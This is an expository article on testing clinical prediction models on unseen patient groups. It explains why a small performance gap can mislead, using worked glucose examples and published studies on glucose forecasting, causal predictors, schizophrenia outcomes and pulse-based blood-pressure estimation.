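# Testing clinical prediction models on unseen patient groups: why a small performance gap can mislead

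## Clinical prediction models, unseen patient groups and the performance gap

A clinical prediction model is a statistical or machine-learned rule that estimates a patient's present condition or future outcome from several pieces of information about them. Developers build the model on one set of patients, called the development population. Doctors elsewhere often use it for patients who differ from that population in age, sex or health.

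Suppose a developer uses the records of adults aged 40 to 64 to build a model that predicts a patient's fasting blood glucose at the next clinic visit. Its inputs, which statisticians also call predictors and machine-learning researchers call features, are age, sex, weight, current medication and the last glucose reading. The predictions are off by an average of 12 mg/dL for other patients in the same age range and 13 mg/dL for patients over 75, who were not included in the developer's records. A hospital with a large geriatric ward sees these figures and asks whether it may use the model there.

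This model is invented, but the hospital's situation is common. *Cardiovascular Risk Prediction in Older Adults* (Colantonio and Bittner, 2025) points out that most of the heart-risk models recommended in current guidelines were developed on data without the very old. These models typically do worse in older adults than in younger ones. The hospital can't tell from the two figures whether a model whose average error rises by only 1 mg/dL is a welcome exception, because they don't show how good an average error of 13 mg/dL is for people over 75.

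### Quantities and risks

The glucose model predicts a quantity, as do models for blood pressure and body fat. Many of the best-known models instead predict a risk, the probability that a patient has a disease now or will suffer some event within a stated time.

One example is SCORE2, a European model. According to the review *Beyond SCORE2*, it uses age, sex, smoking status, systolic blood pressure and non-HDL cholesterol (total cholesterol minus HDL, or "good", cholesterol) to estimate the probability of a first heart attack or stroke, fatal or not, in the next ten years. In *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms*, the SCORE2 working group (2021) derived the model from data on 677,684 people in 13 countries, 30,121 of whom later had one of these events. The model covers ages 40 to 69. A sister group derived a separate model for people over 70, published as *SCORE2-OP risk prediction algorithms*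 (2021).

A predicted quantity is easy to check because an evaluator can subtract it from the measured value. The guide *Developing clinical prediction models* explains that predicted risks are harder to check. A woman with a predicted risk of 14% either has a heart attack or does not, and neither outcome shows whether the 14% was right, so evaluators have to check predicted risks against outcomes in groups of patients.

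### Internal validation, external validation and the unseen group

A model nearly always looks better on the patients used to fit it than on anyone else, because fitting captures chance patterns in their data as well as real ones. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, measured this effect with records from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients. They fitted a model for death within 28 days to all the records, and it reached an AUC of 0.815 (a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They then refitted the model on smaller samples, the smallest of 200 patients, and scored each version on its own sample. On the small samples, the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

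Internal validation corrects for this by estimating, from the development data alone, how the model would perform on new patients from the same population. In cross-validation, a common method, the developer divides the patients into five or ten groups, builds the model on all but one, and tests it on the group left out. The developer repeats this until each group has been left out once, then averages the results to get the estimate. The glucose model's 12 mg/dL could be such an estimate.

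External validation tests a finished model on data that were not used to build it. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) stress in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that the evaluator does not refit any part of the model. Validation tests reproducibility if the new patients resemble the original ones, and transportability if they come from a different population or setting. Riley and colleagues often expect performance to change in the latter case.

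A test on an unseen group is a test on patients of a kind absent or rare in the development population. Machine-learning researchers call such patients' data out-of-distribution. That term describes who the patients are, whereas "internal" and "external" describe where the data came from. A developer who sets aside everyone over 75 before building the model can therefore test an unseen group using the same hospital's records, and an external validation in another country may include no unseen group. Riley and colleagues give the example of UK Biobank, a large British research cohort that recruited only people aged 40 to 69. A model that does well in that cohort may still fail for people aged 35 or 80.

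The ISARIC 4C model estimates the risk that an adult in hospital with Covid-19 will deteriorate. Using data from 74,944 patients, its developers left out one UK region at a time, rebuilt the model on the others and tested it on the omitted region. The AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. This is strong evidence that the model's performance carries over between UK regions, but it doesn't show whether the model would work for children. Collins and colleagues object to calling any model simply "validated" because performance varies with place, time and patients, so a claim of validation should specify the population.

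### How populations differ

Let X stand for a patient's inputs and Y for the outcome. Each population has a distribution of inputs, P(X), a distribution of outcomes, P(Y), and a probability of each outcome for a patient with given inputs, P(Y|X). A prediction model estimates P(Y|X). Any of the three can differ between populations, and so can the way hospitals measure X and Y.

A patient group's case mix is its make-up by age, sex, illness and severity. Applying a model for adults to children, for example, changes the case mix. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) uses this common example and reserves the term "case-mix shift" for a change in the distribution of patient characteristics, P(X), that leaves the distribution of outcomes given those characteristics, P(Y|X), unchanged. In theory such a shift should do no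 harm, because with unlimited data and some overlap between the two populations, the developer would recover the true relation between X and Y, which would hold for both. But real data are finite, and a fitted model tends to be most accurate for the kinds of patients who were most numerous in the development data. In the glucose case the two groups do not overlap in age, so every prediction for a patient over 75 extends a pattern learned from younger people.

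Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, drop the requirement that the relation between inputs and outcome stay fixed, because of a practical problem. Some of them had compared sleep measurements in the general population with those of patients referred to sleep clinics. Even when they chose members of the public who matched the clinic patients on every measured characteristic, prediction was not equally good in both groups, because some reasons for referral are not recorded. An evaluator who sees only the inputs therefore cannot be sure that only the case mix has changed.

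A model can predict poorly in a new group of patients because the outcome is more or less common there. When surgical technique improves and fewer patients die, for example, a model from the older period predicts too many deaths. Collins and colleagues use this case to show how a model can drift without being changed. Outcome rates also differ by region, so the SCORE2 working group adjusted its model to the rates of disease in each region of Europe. For a 50-year-old male smoker with the same blood pressure and cholesterol, SCORE2 gives a ten-year risk of 5.9% in low-risk countries and 14.0% in very-high-risk ones. Without the adjustment, the model would be wrong in at least one of these regions.

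The relation between a model's inputs and the outcome can change with age, but knowing this does not tell an evaluator how a particular model will perform in old people. Colantonio and Bittner report that diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol multiply the risk of heart disease by less in old people than in younger ones, although an old person with any of these conditions has a higher absolute risk. Old people are also more likely to die of something else first, and a model that ignores those deaths may predict too many heart attacks. Both effects could lead a model built on middle-aged adults to overstate risk in old people. SCORE OP is a version for older people of SCORE, the predecessor of SCORE2. Its developers reasoned that SCORE's weights for the usual risk factors were probably too large for old people, because few of the people whose data were used to build SCORE were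 over 70. But in a study of older people in Berlin, *Performance of risk prediction scores for cardiovascular mortality in older persons*, the original SCORE's ten-year predictions were better calibrated than SCORE OP's, although SCORE OP ranked patients slightly better.

**Different measurement.** Scanners from two manufacturers can produce different images of the same lung, and two clinicians of unequal skill can record different findings from the same examination. Wan and colleagues count both as differences between populations because the model receives different inputs, even though the patients may be alike. In the glucose case, a laboratory method that reads 5 mg/dL too high would be enough to create such a difference.

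These differences usually occur together. In the Swedish heart-attack registry that Elayan and colleagues used, both the case mix and the rate of cardiac arrest after discharge changed over the years. People over 75 may well differ from people of 50 in all four respects, and some of these differences can make prediction easier while others make it harder. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a review, therefore recommends first comparing the case mixes, including outcomes.

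### Measures of performance

The simplest measure of error for a model that predicts a quantity is the mean absolute error (MAE). It is the average size of the difference between predicted and true values, in the same units as the quantity.

If the true glucose values are 100, 120 and 150 mg/dL and the model predicts 102, 116 and 156, the absolute errors are 2, 4 and 6. The mean absolute error (MAE) is therefore (2 + 4 + 6) / 3 = 4 mg/dL.

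The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root. Large misses weigh more heavily in it.

For errors of 2, 4 and 6 mg/dL, the mean absolute error (MAE) is 4 mg/dL and the root mean squared error (RMSE) is √((4 + 16 + 36) / 3) ≈ 4.3 mg/dL. For errors of 0, 0 and 12 mg/dL, the MAE is still 4 mg/dL, but the RMSE is √(144 / 3) ≈ 6.9 mg/dL.

Which of the two is better for a hospital depends on whether one error of 12 is worse for patients than three errors of 4, as is often the case with glucose.

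When a model predicts a risk, evaluators first look at how well it ranks patients. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the c statistic) measures this as the chance that a patient who has the outcome received a higher predicted risk than a patient who does not.

Two patients with the outcome had predicted risks of 30% and 12%, and three without it had 20%, 10% and 5%. Pairing each patient who had the outcome with each who didn't gives six pairs. The patient with the outcome had the higher predicted risk in five of them (the exception is 12% against 20%), so the AUC is 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

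No fixed AUC counts as good. Riley and colleagues note that 0.8 may be high in a field with strong predictors and 0.6 may be high in one without them, and that the AUC also depends on the case mix. The AUC does not reflect the size of the predicted risks, so halving every prediction in the example would leave it at 0.83.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs.

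Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk for each of 100 patients. It is well calibrated at that level if 30 of them have the event. If 45 do, the ratio of observed to expected events is 45/30 = 1.5, and the model underestimates the risk.

An overall ratio of observed to expected deaths near 1 can hide errors that cancel out. Riley and colleagues built a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack on 2,188 patients and tested it on 38,642 others from the same trial. When a patient who died was paired with one who survived, the model gave the higher risk to the one who died in 81% of pairs. The overall ratio was 1.01, but predicted risks above 20% were too high. Riley and colleagues still judged the model possibly useful, because doctors make their decisions at risks of around 5 to 10%, where predicted and observed rates agreed well.

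### The performance gap and its sign

The performance gap is the model's error on the unseen group minus its error on new patients from the development population. For scores where higher is better, such as the AUC, the gap is the score on the new patients minus the score on the unseen group. A positive gap therefore always means that the model does worse on the unseen group.

An MAE of 13 mg/dL in patients over 75 and 12 mg/dL in patients aged 40 to 64 gives a gap of 13 − 12 = +1 mg/dL. An AUC of 0.74 in patients over 75 and 0.78 in patients aged 40 to 64 gives a gap of 0.78 − 0.74 = +0.04.

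A performance gap is harder to interpret for calibration, because the ideal ratio of observed to expected events is 1 and a model can miss it in either direction. If the ratio is 0.9 in one group and 1.1 in the other, the gap is 0.2, yet the model is about equally far off in both. Reporting the two ratios separately is more informative than reporting the gap.

The definition specifies "fresh" patients because a model's performance on the patients it was fitted to overstates how well it predicts. If an evaluator takes the first figure from those patients, the gap will look larger than it is.

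Such comparisons are common in the medical literature. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a systematic review of 45 studies of models for sepsis after surgery, compares AUCs from development or internal testing with those from later patients or other hospitals. One model's AUC fell from 0.892 to 0.782, a gap of +0.11. A model for liver-transplant patients went from 0.731 to 0.755, a gap of −0.024. A third went from 0.738 to 0.730. The reviewers rightly call it "relatively stable", but its AUC in new patients is still well below the first model's 0.782. Only 9 of the 45 studies reported an explicit analysis of calibration, so for most of these models a reader cannot tell whether the predicted risks were accurate in either the original or the new patients.

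The same is true of the geriatric ward's gap of +1 mg/dL. A gap that small can occur when a model is weak in both age groups, or when the new patients happen to be easier to predict. The ward's doctors also have each patient's last glucose reading in the chart. If they assumed that it would stay the same and missed by 13 mg/dL on average, the model would not help them. The evaluator has to find out how accurate the model is for these patients and what it adds to what their doctors already know.

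## Why a small gap can come from a weak model

If the glucose model simply predicted the average glucose value for every patient, it would be useless to doctors. But in any new group with the same average and spread of values, its error would be the same as in the original group. Its performance gap would then be zero, which could match the gap of an excellent model.

### Splitting the error in two

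Patients with identical inputs often have different outcomes. Two 78-year-old women with the same weight, medication and last glucose reading will rarely have the same glucose at their next visit, yet any rule that uses only those inputs must give them the same prediction. Every group of patients therefore has a least achievable error, which is the average error of the best possible rule for that group using all the available inputs. A model's excess is the amount by which its average error exceeds this minimum. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) defines excess in nearly the same way. It compares a model with the best rule of a stated type, such as a weighted sum of the inputs, so the excess also depends on the type.

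Write L for the least achievable error and E for the excess. Then:

error in the development population = L(dev) + E(dev)

error in the unseen group = L(new) + E(new)

performance gap = [L(new) − L(dev)] + [E(new) − E(dev)]

The first bracket is the change in how hard the patients are to predict, which is the same for every model. The second is the change in the model's excess error. Because only this change enters the gap, an excess of 7 mg/dL in both populations cancels out, just as an excess of 1 mg/dL would.

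The geriatric ward's two figures, 12 and 13 mg/dL, fit at least three very different situations:

| Situation | Least achievable error, 40–64 → over 75 | Excess, 40–64 → over 75 | Model's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 11 → 12 | 1 → 1 | 12 → 13 | +1 |
| Weak model | 5 → 6 | 7 → 7 | 12 → 13 | +1 |
| Failing model, easier patients | 11 → 5 | 1 → 8 | 12 → 13 | +1 |

The good model is about as accurate as the inputs allow in both age groups. The weak model wastes most of the information in its inputs, and does so equally for everyone. The failing model was nearly perfect at home and is poor on the ward, but the older patients' glucose happens to vary so little that even poor predictions land fairly close. (An AUC can stay steady for a similar reason, when the new group's patients are easier to rank.)

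An evaluator can't determine the least achievable error directly from the data, but another model's error gives an upper bound on it. If another model has an error of only 9 mg/dL on the same patients over 75, then the first model's excess error there is at least 4 mg/dL. When an evaluator compares two models on the same patients, the least achievable error cancels because it is part of both errors, so the difference between the models' errors equals the difference between their excess errors.

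Comparing two models by their gaps also removes it, but at a price. For models A and B,

gap of A − gap of B = [E(A, new) − E(B, new)] − [E(A, dev) − E(B, dev)]

Because the last bracket is subtracted, every mg/dL by which A's error exceeds B's in the development population improves A's standing in a ranking by gap. A developer could therefore improve a model's rank by making it less accurate in the development population, without changing its predictions for the unseen group.

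### Three models with known errors

In an invented example the least achievable error can be calculated, so the whole split is visible. Let the outcome be a patient's next glucose value, in mg/dL above or below the average, and let it follow the rule

Y = 6·X1 + 8·X2 + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 6. X1 is the patient's weight and X2 the last glucose reading, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They are independent of each other, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic short. In the development population a laboratory measures X2 exactly. On the ward, nurses use a portable meter that adds random error with a variance of 0.5. Nothing else differs.

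Three developers each build a model on unlimited data from the development population. One predicts the average for everyone, one uses weight alone, and one uses both inputs. The parts of Y are independent, so their variances add, and each model's mean squared error is the total variance of the parts it leaves out.

The constant leaves out every source of variation, so its mean squared error is 36 + 64 + 36 = 136 and its root mean squared error (RMSE) is √136 ≈ 11.7. The weight model leaves out the reading and the noise, so its mean squared error is 64 + 36 = 100 and its RMSE is 10.0. Neither model uses the meter, so each has the same RMSE on the ward as at home. The model with both inputs leaves out only the noise at home, where its RMSE is √36 = 6.0. On the ward it multiplies the meter's error by 8, which adds 64 × 0.5 = 32 to its mean squared error and raises its RMSE to √68 ≈ 8.2.

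The lowest achievable RMSE on the ward is above 6.0 because the meter adds measurement noise to X2. The recorded reading has a variance of 1.5, of which only 1 comes from X2 itself. If all the quantities are normally distributed, the best rule shrinks each recorded value to two thirds of its size and still leaves a third of the variance in X2 unexplained. The lowest achievable mean squared error is then 36 + 64/3 ≈ 57.3, an RMSE of about 7.6.

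| Model | RMSE, development | RMSE, ward | Gap | Excess squared error, development | Excess squared error, ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 11.7 | 11.7 | 0 | 100 | 78.7 |
| Weight alone | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 64 | 42.7 |
| Both inputs | 6.0 | 8.2 | +2.2 | 0 | 10.7 |

The model with the largest gap is the most accurate in both populations. A hospital that chose a model for its smaller gap would get an RMSE of 10.0 or 11.7 instead of 8.2.

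The last two columns also show that the zeros are something of an accident. Prediction got harder on the ward, by 21.3 in squared units. But the reading is less informative there because the meter is worse, so a model that ignores the reading loses less by ignoring it, and its excess error over the best possible model falls by the same 21.3. For the model with both inputs, squared error rises by 32. Two thirds of that rise would affect even the best possible model. The other third arises because the model gives the portable meter as much weight as the laboratory. The developer could remove that third by lowering the weight on the reading from 8 to about 5.3 for this ward.

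### The ratio of errors in GlucoBench

Some evaluators divide the two errors instead of subtracting them, but the ratio has the same weakness. In the invented example, it is 1.00 for the constant and 1.37 for the best model.

*GlucoBench* (Sergazinov, Chun and colleagues, 2024) used such a ratio on data from real patients. It compared eight forecasting methods on five public datasets from continuous glucose monitors, which in these datasets recorded a value every five minutes. Each method forecast the next hour. The ranking of the methods is now mostly of historical interest, but the tables are unusually complete, so a reader can check the ratio against the errors.

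In each dataset, the team trained the methods on the earlier readings of 90% of the patients and tested them on the last 16 hours of those patients' readings. The other 10% served as the out-of-distribution test. The team measured generalisation by dividing each method's mean absolute error on the new patients by its error on the known ones. They concluded that the deep-learning methods generalised considerably better than linear regression and ARIMA, a classical method for time series, and attributed this to the deep models' ability to capture and recall more patterns.

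The results below compare linear regression with the Transformer, a type of deep neural network, when both forecast from past glucose values alone. Errors are in mg/dL.

| Dataset (patients) | Linear, known → new | Change | Transformer, known → new | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broll (5) | 9.71 → 9.83 | +1% | 13.20 → 12.28 | −7% |
| Colás (201) | 4.35 → 4.41 | +1% | 5.65 → 5.24 | −7% |
| Dubosson (7) | 9.97 → 11.90 | +19% | 14.04 → 12.98 | −8% |
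| Hall (56) | 6.33 → 6.62 | +5% | 6.78 → 7.07 | +4% |
| Weinstock (192) | 11.46 → 13.09 | +14% | 11.22 → 11.91 | +6% |

The Transformer has a better ratio than linear regression on all five datasets but a larger error on new patients on four of them. On the Colás data, its error is even lower for new patients than for known ones, but its error for known patients is higher than linear regression's for either group. Weinstock is the only dataset where the Transformer has both the better ratio and the smaller error on new patients.

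The results for the other methods are consistent with this. Linear regression had the lowest error on new patients in the Colás and Dubosson data. XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees and is not a deep network, had the lowest in the Broll and Hall data. Simple methods do not always do best, though. When the team also gave the methods information such as age and time of day, the Transformer had the lowest error on Hall, at 6.29.

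The Broll and Dubosson figures are uncertain because the held-out tenth of each dataset is a single person and the team drew only two random splits. For linear regression on Dubosson, the reported standard error is 3.5 mg/dL, three times the difference between the two methods. The Colás difference is more reliable, at 0.83 with standard errors of 0.20 and 0.28. The comparison also tests known patients on 16 hours each and new patients on their whole record, so the ratio partly reflects which hours the test covers. The new patients come from the same studies as the known ones, so they are hardly a new kind of patient.

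Even so, the ratio is a poor guide to choosing a forecaster. Sergazinov and colleagues recommend simple models when data are scarce. This advice is more consistent with their table of errors than with their remark about generalisation.

### Models restricted to fewer inputs

The weight model in the invented example was stable because it ignored the input that changed. Some researchers recommend doing this deliberately, by building the model only on causes of the outcome. Smoking contributes to diabetes in one region and presumably does in the next, whereas having health insurance may be associated with diabetes in one region for reasons that don't hold elsewhere.

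A theorem supports the idea when the inputs include every direct cause of the outcome, and the new population differs in how common those causes are but not in how they produce the outcome. Under these conditions, a model built on the causes has the smallest worst-case error over all such populations, however extreme. Other models may still do much better in a population that differs only mildly.

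Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They sorted each task's inputs by hand, drawing on published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They classed an input as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the input. A wider "arguably causal" set added inputs whose effect on the outcome was plausible or ran both ways. In the diabetes task, 4 of the 25 inputs were classed as causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity was arguably causal because it raises the risk of diabetes, and insulin treatment can add weight. They left high blood pressure out of both sets because diabetes causes it.

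They then trained about 42,000 models on the different sets of inputs and measured each model's accuracy in the population it was trained on and in a new one. In the diabetes task, the two populations differed by race. Models with all the inputs had the highest accuracy in both populations in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. Five tasks included consequences of the outcome as inputs, such as high blood pressure for diabetes, and in all five, adding these to the causes improved accuracy in the new population.

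In 7 of the 16 tasks, the models restricted to causes had so little information that they essentially predicted the more common outcome for everyone. One of these tasks was predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal set held 5 of 7,491 inputs. It was the only task in which the restricted models lost less accuracy in the new population than the full models did, and this was because they predicted the same outcome for every patient.

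A weak model can also have a large gap. In 7 tasks, the full models had higher accuracy and a significantly smaller gap than the causal models. For example, a model that predicts survival for everyone is 90% accurate in a group of hospitals where 90% of patients survive, but 85% accurate in a group where 85% survive. Its accuracy falls by five points even though it has learned nothing that could fail to carry over. The decomposition allows for this because the patients' part and the model's part can each widen or narrow the gap.

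Why did the theory help so little? Later work gives three answers, which are compatible with one another.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined an appendix in which Nastl and Hardt plot how much the relation between each input and the outcome changes from one population to the other. In the three tasks that Machlanski and colleagues examined, many of the inputs labelled causal were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most, including place of birth and race in a task about income, and age in one about public health insurance. For many of the other inputs, the relation hardly changed. On this reading, the restricted models dropped stable inputs and kept unstable ones, so the experiment never tested the theory's claim. That seems right about the theory, but it is less reassuring for developers, because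 Nastl and Hardt chose their causal inputs more carefully than most developers could and still picked ones that shifted. Nastl and Hardt had also said that their results cast doubt on whether the theory's assumptions hold in practice, not on the theorem itself.

In *When Shifts Happen*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues blame hidden factors that influence both the inputs and the outcome and that differ between populations. Poverty might be one, since it affects both diet and diabetes, is missing from most medical records, and is more common in some regions. An input such as insurance status doesn't cause diabetes but is related to poverty, so adding it can make the model's predictions more stable. They compare methods on the same three sets of inputs as Nastl and Hardt, and their results also show that a weak model can have a small gap. With all inputs, XGBoost's accuracy fell 8.2 points,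 from 85.2% in the original population to 77.0% in the new one. IRM, a method designed to find relations that hold in every population, fell only 6.3 points, from 71.2% to 64.9%. VREX, designed for the same purpose, rose from 59.7% to 63.1%. Ranking the methods by gap puts VREX first and XGBoost last, even though XGBoost was the most accurate in the new population and VREX the least.

The third answer comes from Kostin and colleagues, who give two reasons why ordinary models so often beat those restricted to stable inputs. Developers usually can't tell from their own data which inputs are stable, and even if they could, those inputs may predict poorly in the population at hand. Kostin and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer model that is moved between populations with different skin tones. One symptom looks different depending on skin tone, while another looks the same. A model restricted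 to the causes of the disease is safe, but it discards both symptoms, including the one that would still have worked well.

### Effective robustness

Ranking models by gap can favor those that perform poorly in their original population. One fix is to compare each model only with others that perform equally well there. Effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020 for programs that classify photographs, makes this comparison. The evaluator tests many models on both populations and plots each as a point, with its score in the original population on the horizontal axis and its score in the new population on the vertical axis. A line through the points gives the score expected in the new population for each score in the original one. A model's effective robustness is its vertical distance above or below that line.

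Suppose models that score 80% on familiar patient groups typically score 70% on unseen ones, and models that score 90% on familiar groups typically score 82% on unseen ones. A model that scores 80% and 73% then does 3 points better than expected, and one that scores 90% and 82% does exactly as well as expected. A model that makes the same prediction for every patient no longer gets credit for doing equally badly everywhere, as long as the expected score reflects other models that are equally poor. Comparing models this way helps a researcher tell whether a training method does more than raise accuracy in general, but a hospital would still prefer the model that scores 82% on unseen groups.

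The line also requires models whose scores differ on the original dataset. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) encountered this problem in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, which compared 15 image-recognition networks on white blood cells. They left each network unchanged, trained a simple classifier on its output using images from one dataset, and tested it on three others with different microscopes and preparation. Their main score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common cell types equally. All 15 networks scored between 0.980 and 0.997 on the original dataset, but between 0.386 and 0.704 on the dataset that differed most from it.

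Fitting a line to such points is nearly useless, because the score it predicts depends almost entirely on which networks the evaluator happened to include. DinoBloom-L, which had the highest score on the original images, dropped from 0.997 there to 0.552 on the new ones. RedDino dropped from 0.994 to 0.704, the best result on the new images. A line through those two points has a slope of about −51. If DinoBloom-L is replaced with the network that came last on the new images, which dropped from 0.981 to 0.386, the slope becomes about +24. Sharma and Tapadiva found that ranking networks by their distance from the line gave the same order as ranking them by their scores on the new images, and they set the measure aside.

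When every model scores about the same on patient groups seen in training, the plain gap also ranks the models in the same order as their scores on the new images, because only those scores differ much between models. The gap doesn't mislead in that case, but it adds no information to the scores on the new images.

### When a large gap is a real warning

A large gap shows that something the model relied on has changed or that the new patients are much harder to predict, and either is worth knowing before anyone uses the model. An evaluator who saw only the blood-cell networks' scores of 0.98 and above would have had no reason to expect any of them to drop to 0.4 in another laboratory.

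GlucoBench contains two examples. When Sergazinov and colleagues gave linear regression the date and time of each reading in the Broll data, its error fell from 9.71 to 8.41 mg/dL on known patients but rose from 9.83 to 16.80 on held-out patients. In the Dubosson data, they added heart rate, insulin doses and other measurements as well as the date and time. The error on known patients barely changed, at 10.03 mg/dL, but the error on new patients was a physically meaningless 67,549 mg/dL. With one held-out person per split, neither held-out error is a precise estimate. But an evaluator who had tested only known patients would have kept the extra inputs in the Broll model, and might well have kept them in the Dubosson model.

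A moderate gap can be an early sign of a dependence that will matter more elsewhere. In the invented example, the model with both inputs has the largest gap but still beats the other two on the ward. Its mean squared error is 36 + 64v, where v is the variance of the meter's error. At v = 0.5 the model is well ahead. At v = 1 its RMSE is 10.0, no better than weight alone, and once v passes about 1.56, predicting the average for everyone would be more accurate. If the relation between the reading and the outcome reversed, from +8 to −8, the model's RMSE would be 17.1, while the weight model's would still be 10.0. Machlanski and colleagues simulated a reversal of this kind, and the model restricted to the cause did perform better. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, too, restricting the inputs helps only when the shift is strong.

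This also means that a small gap on one unseen group is weak evidence about the next. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analyzes this in a case simple enough to solve exactly, with two equally common outcomes and two inputs. One, the stable input, matches the outcome equally often in every population. The other is a shortcut, which predicts the outcome in the development population for a reason that need not hold elsewhere. Li proves that a model trained by a standard method will follow the shortcut whenever the shortcut matches the outcome more often than the stable input does in the development data.

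With the values in Li's simulation, the stable input is right 77.5% of the time in every group, so a rule based on it has an error of 22.5% and a gap of zero. The shortcut is right 90% of the time in the development population, so the trained model follows it and has an error of 10%. In one unseen group, the shortcut is right 85% of the time. The model's error rises to 15%, a gap of only 5 points, and it still beats the stable rule. In another group, the shortcut is right 35% of the time, and the model's error of 65% is much higher than the stable rule's and worse than tossing a coin.

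Which of the two is preferable depends on who is choosing. A manufacturer that sells one model to several hundred hospitals can't test it in all of them, and may reasonably give up some accuracy in the average hospital to avoid very poor performance in a few. But a stable model is useful only if its error is low enough, so the manufacturer has to look at the errors as well as the gaps.

A geriatric ward that has recorded outcomes for some of its own patients can compare the candidate models on those patients directly, so it doesn't need a guarantee against the worst case. Kostin and colleagues show that, for linear models, the number of patients needed to pick the better model reliably is inversely proportional to the difference between the candidates' mean squared errors. If the difference is half as large, the ward needs about twice as many patients. With fewer than that, no method can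 reliably pick the better model.

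## What tests on other ages, sexes, illnesses and hospitals have found

Researchers who tested clinical prediction models on unseen groups have reported performance gaps of all sizes, including negative ones. The size of the gap has been a poor guide to whether a model was useful. For example, two teams working on schizophrenia found nearly the same gap, but one team's models were little better than guessing, while the other's remained somewhat useful.

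### Response to antipsychotic drugs

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used data on 1,513 patients from five trials of antipsychotic drugs. Two trials were of adults with chronic schizophrenia (430 and 481 patients), one was of adults in a first episode (321), one of older adults (99) and one of teenagers (182). For each trial, they built a model that used 217 inputs, including symptom scores, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict whether a patient would be in remission after four weeks. They then tested each model on the other four trials.

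Their score, balanced accuracy, is the average of the model's accuracy on patients in remission and its accuracy on the other patients. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Test patients | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients used to fit the model | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Fresh patients from the same trial (cross-validation) | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
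| Patients from another trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from the fifth trial, after fitting to the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The models in Chekroud and colleagues' study had an accuracy of 0.72 on the patients used to fit them, an average of 0.60 on new patients from the same trial, and 0.54 on patients from other trials. Chekroud and colleagues conclude that the models were highly accurate in their own trial and no better than chance elsewhere, and a University of Cologne press release makes the same claim in its title, *Clinical predictive models created by AI are accurate but study-specific*. The high accuracy in that conclusion is the 0.72. The performance gap, which compares new patients from the same trial with patients from other trials, is only 0.60 − 0.54 = +0.06. Two thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 therefore occurred within the same trial, and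 in two of the five trials the models had no detectable accuracy on new patients from that trial.

The trial of older adults was also too small to support a firm conclusion. Only 24 of its 99 patients went into remission, so the 95% margin of error on balanced accuracy was about ±0.11. A model that worked as well for older adults as for patients like those it was trained on could easily have failed to beat chance in this trial.

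Chekroud and colleagues suspect that the models did badly because the patients differed too much between trials, the data lacked useful information such as patients' social circumstances, or outcomes depended on how each trial recruited and treated people. In *The path toward generalizable clinical prediction models*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) attribute the poor results to the number of inputs. When patients are few, adding inputs beyond a certain point makes predictions worse, and the trial of older adults had more than twice as many inputs as patients. They combined 18 placebo-controlled trials with 4,634 participants, cut the inputs to 33 and reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.64. In 1,463 participants from trials that compared drugs with one another, the average was 0.67.

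*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* describes models built on 594 people with established schizophrenia and others built on 323 people in a first episode of psychosis, each then tested on the other cohort. Balanced accuracy for predicting remission after three months was 62.4% to 69% in the cohort a model was built on and 63.5% to 65.7% in the other cohort. With only eight or nine inputs, it was still 65.3%.

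The gap in that test was at most 5.5 percentage points, about the same as the 6 points in the five trials. A hospital should still view the two results very differently, because one set of models scored 54% and the other about 65%. Even 65% is modest, since such a model gets about a third of patients wrong, averaged across those who do and don't go into remission.

### Blood pressure from the pulse

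Several research groups have trained neural networks to estimate blood pressure from the pulse waveform recorded by a light sensor on the fingertip. Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff (2025), in *Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation*, trained one type of network on different sets of patients and tested each version on outside datasets. One version was trained on 1,158 patients undergoing surgery and another on 1,069 patients in intensive care. The table gives these two versions' mean absolute errors for systolic pressure (the upper reading), in mmHg.

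| Test patients | Surgical model | Gap | Intensive-care model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh patients from the model's own source | 12.70 | | 15.47 | |
| Patients from the other model's source | 20.29 | +7.59 | 14.87 | −0.60 |
| Sensors (1,195 intensive-care patients) | 18.45 | +5.75 | 35.66 | +20.19 |
| UCI (10,793 people) | 25.05 | +12.35 | 40.60 | +25.13 |
| PPGBP (218 people with cardiovascular conditions) | 18.69 | +5.99 | 35.66 | +20.19 |
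| BCG (40 people, mostly healthy) | 10.05 | −2.65 | 17.14 | +1.67 |

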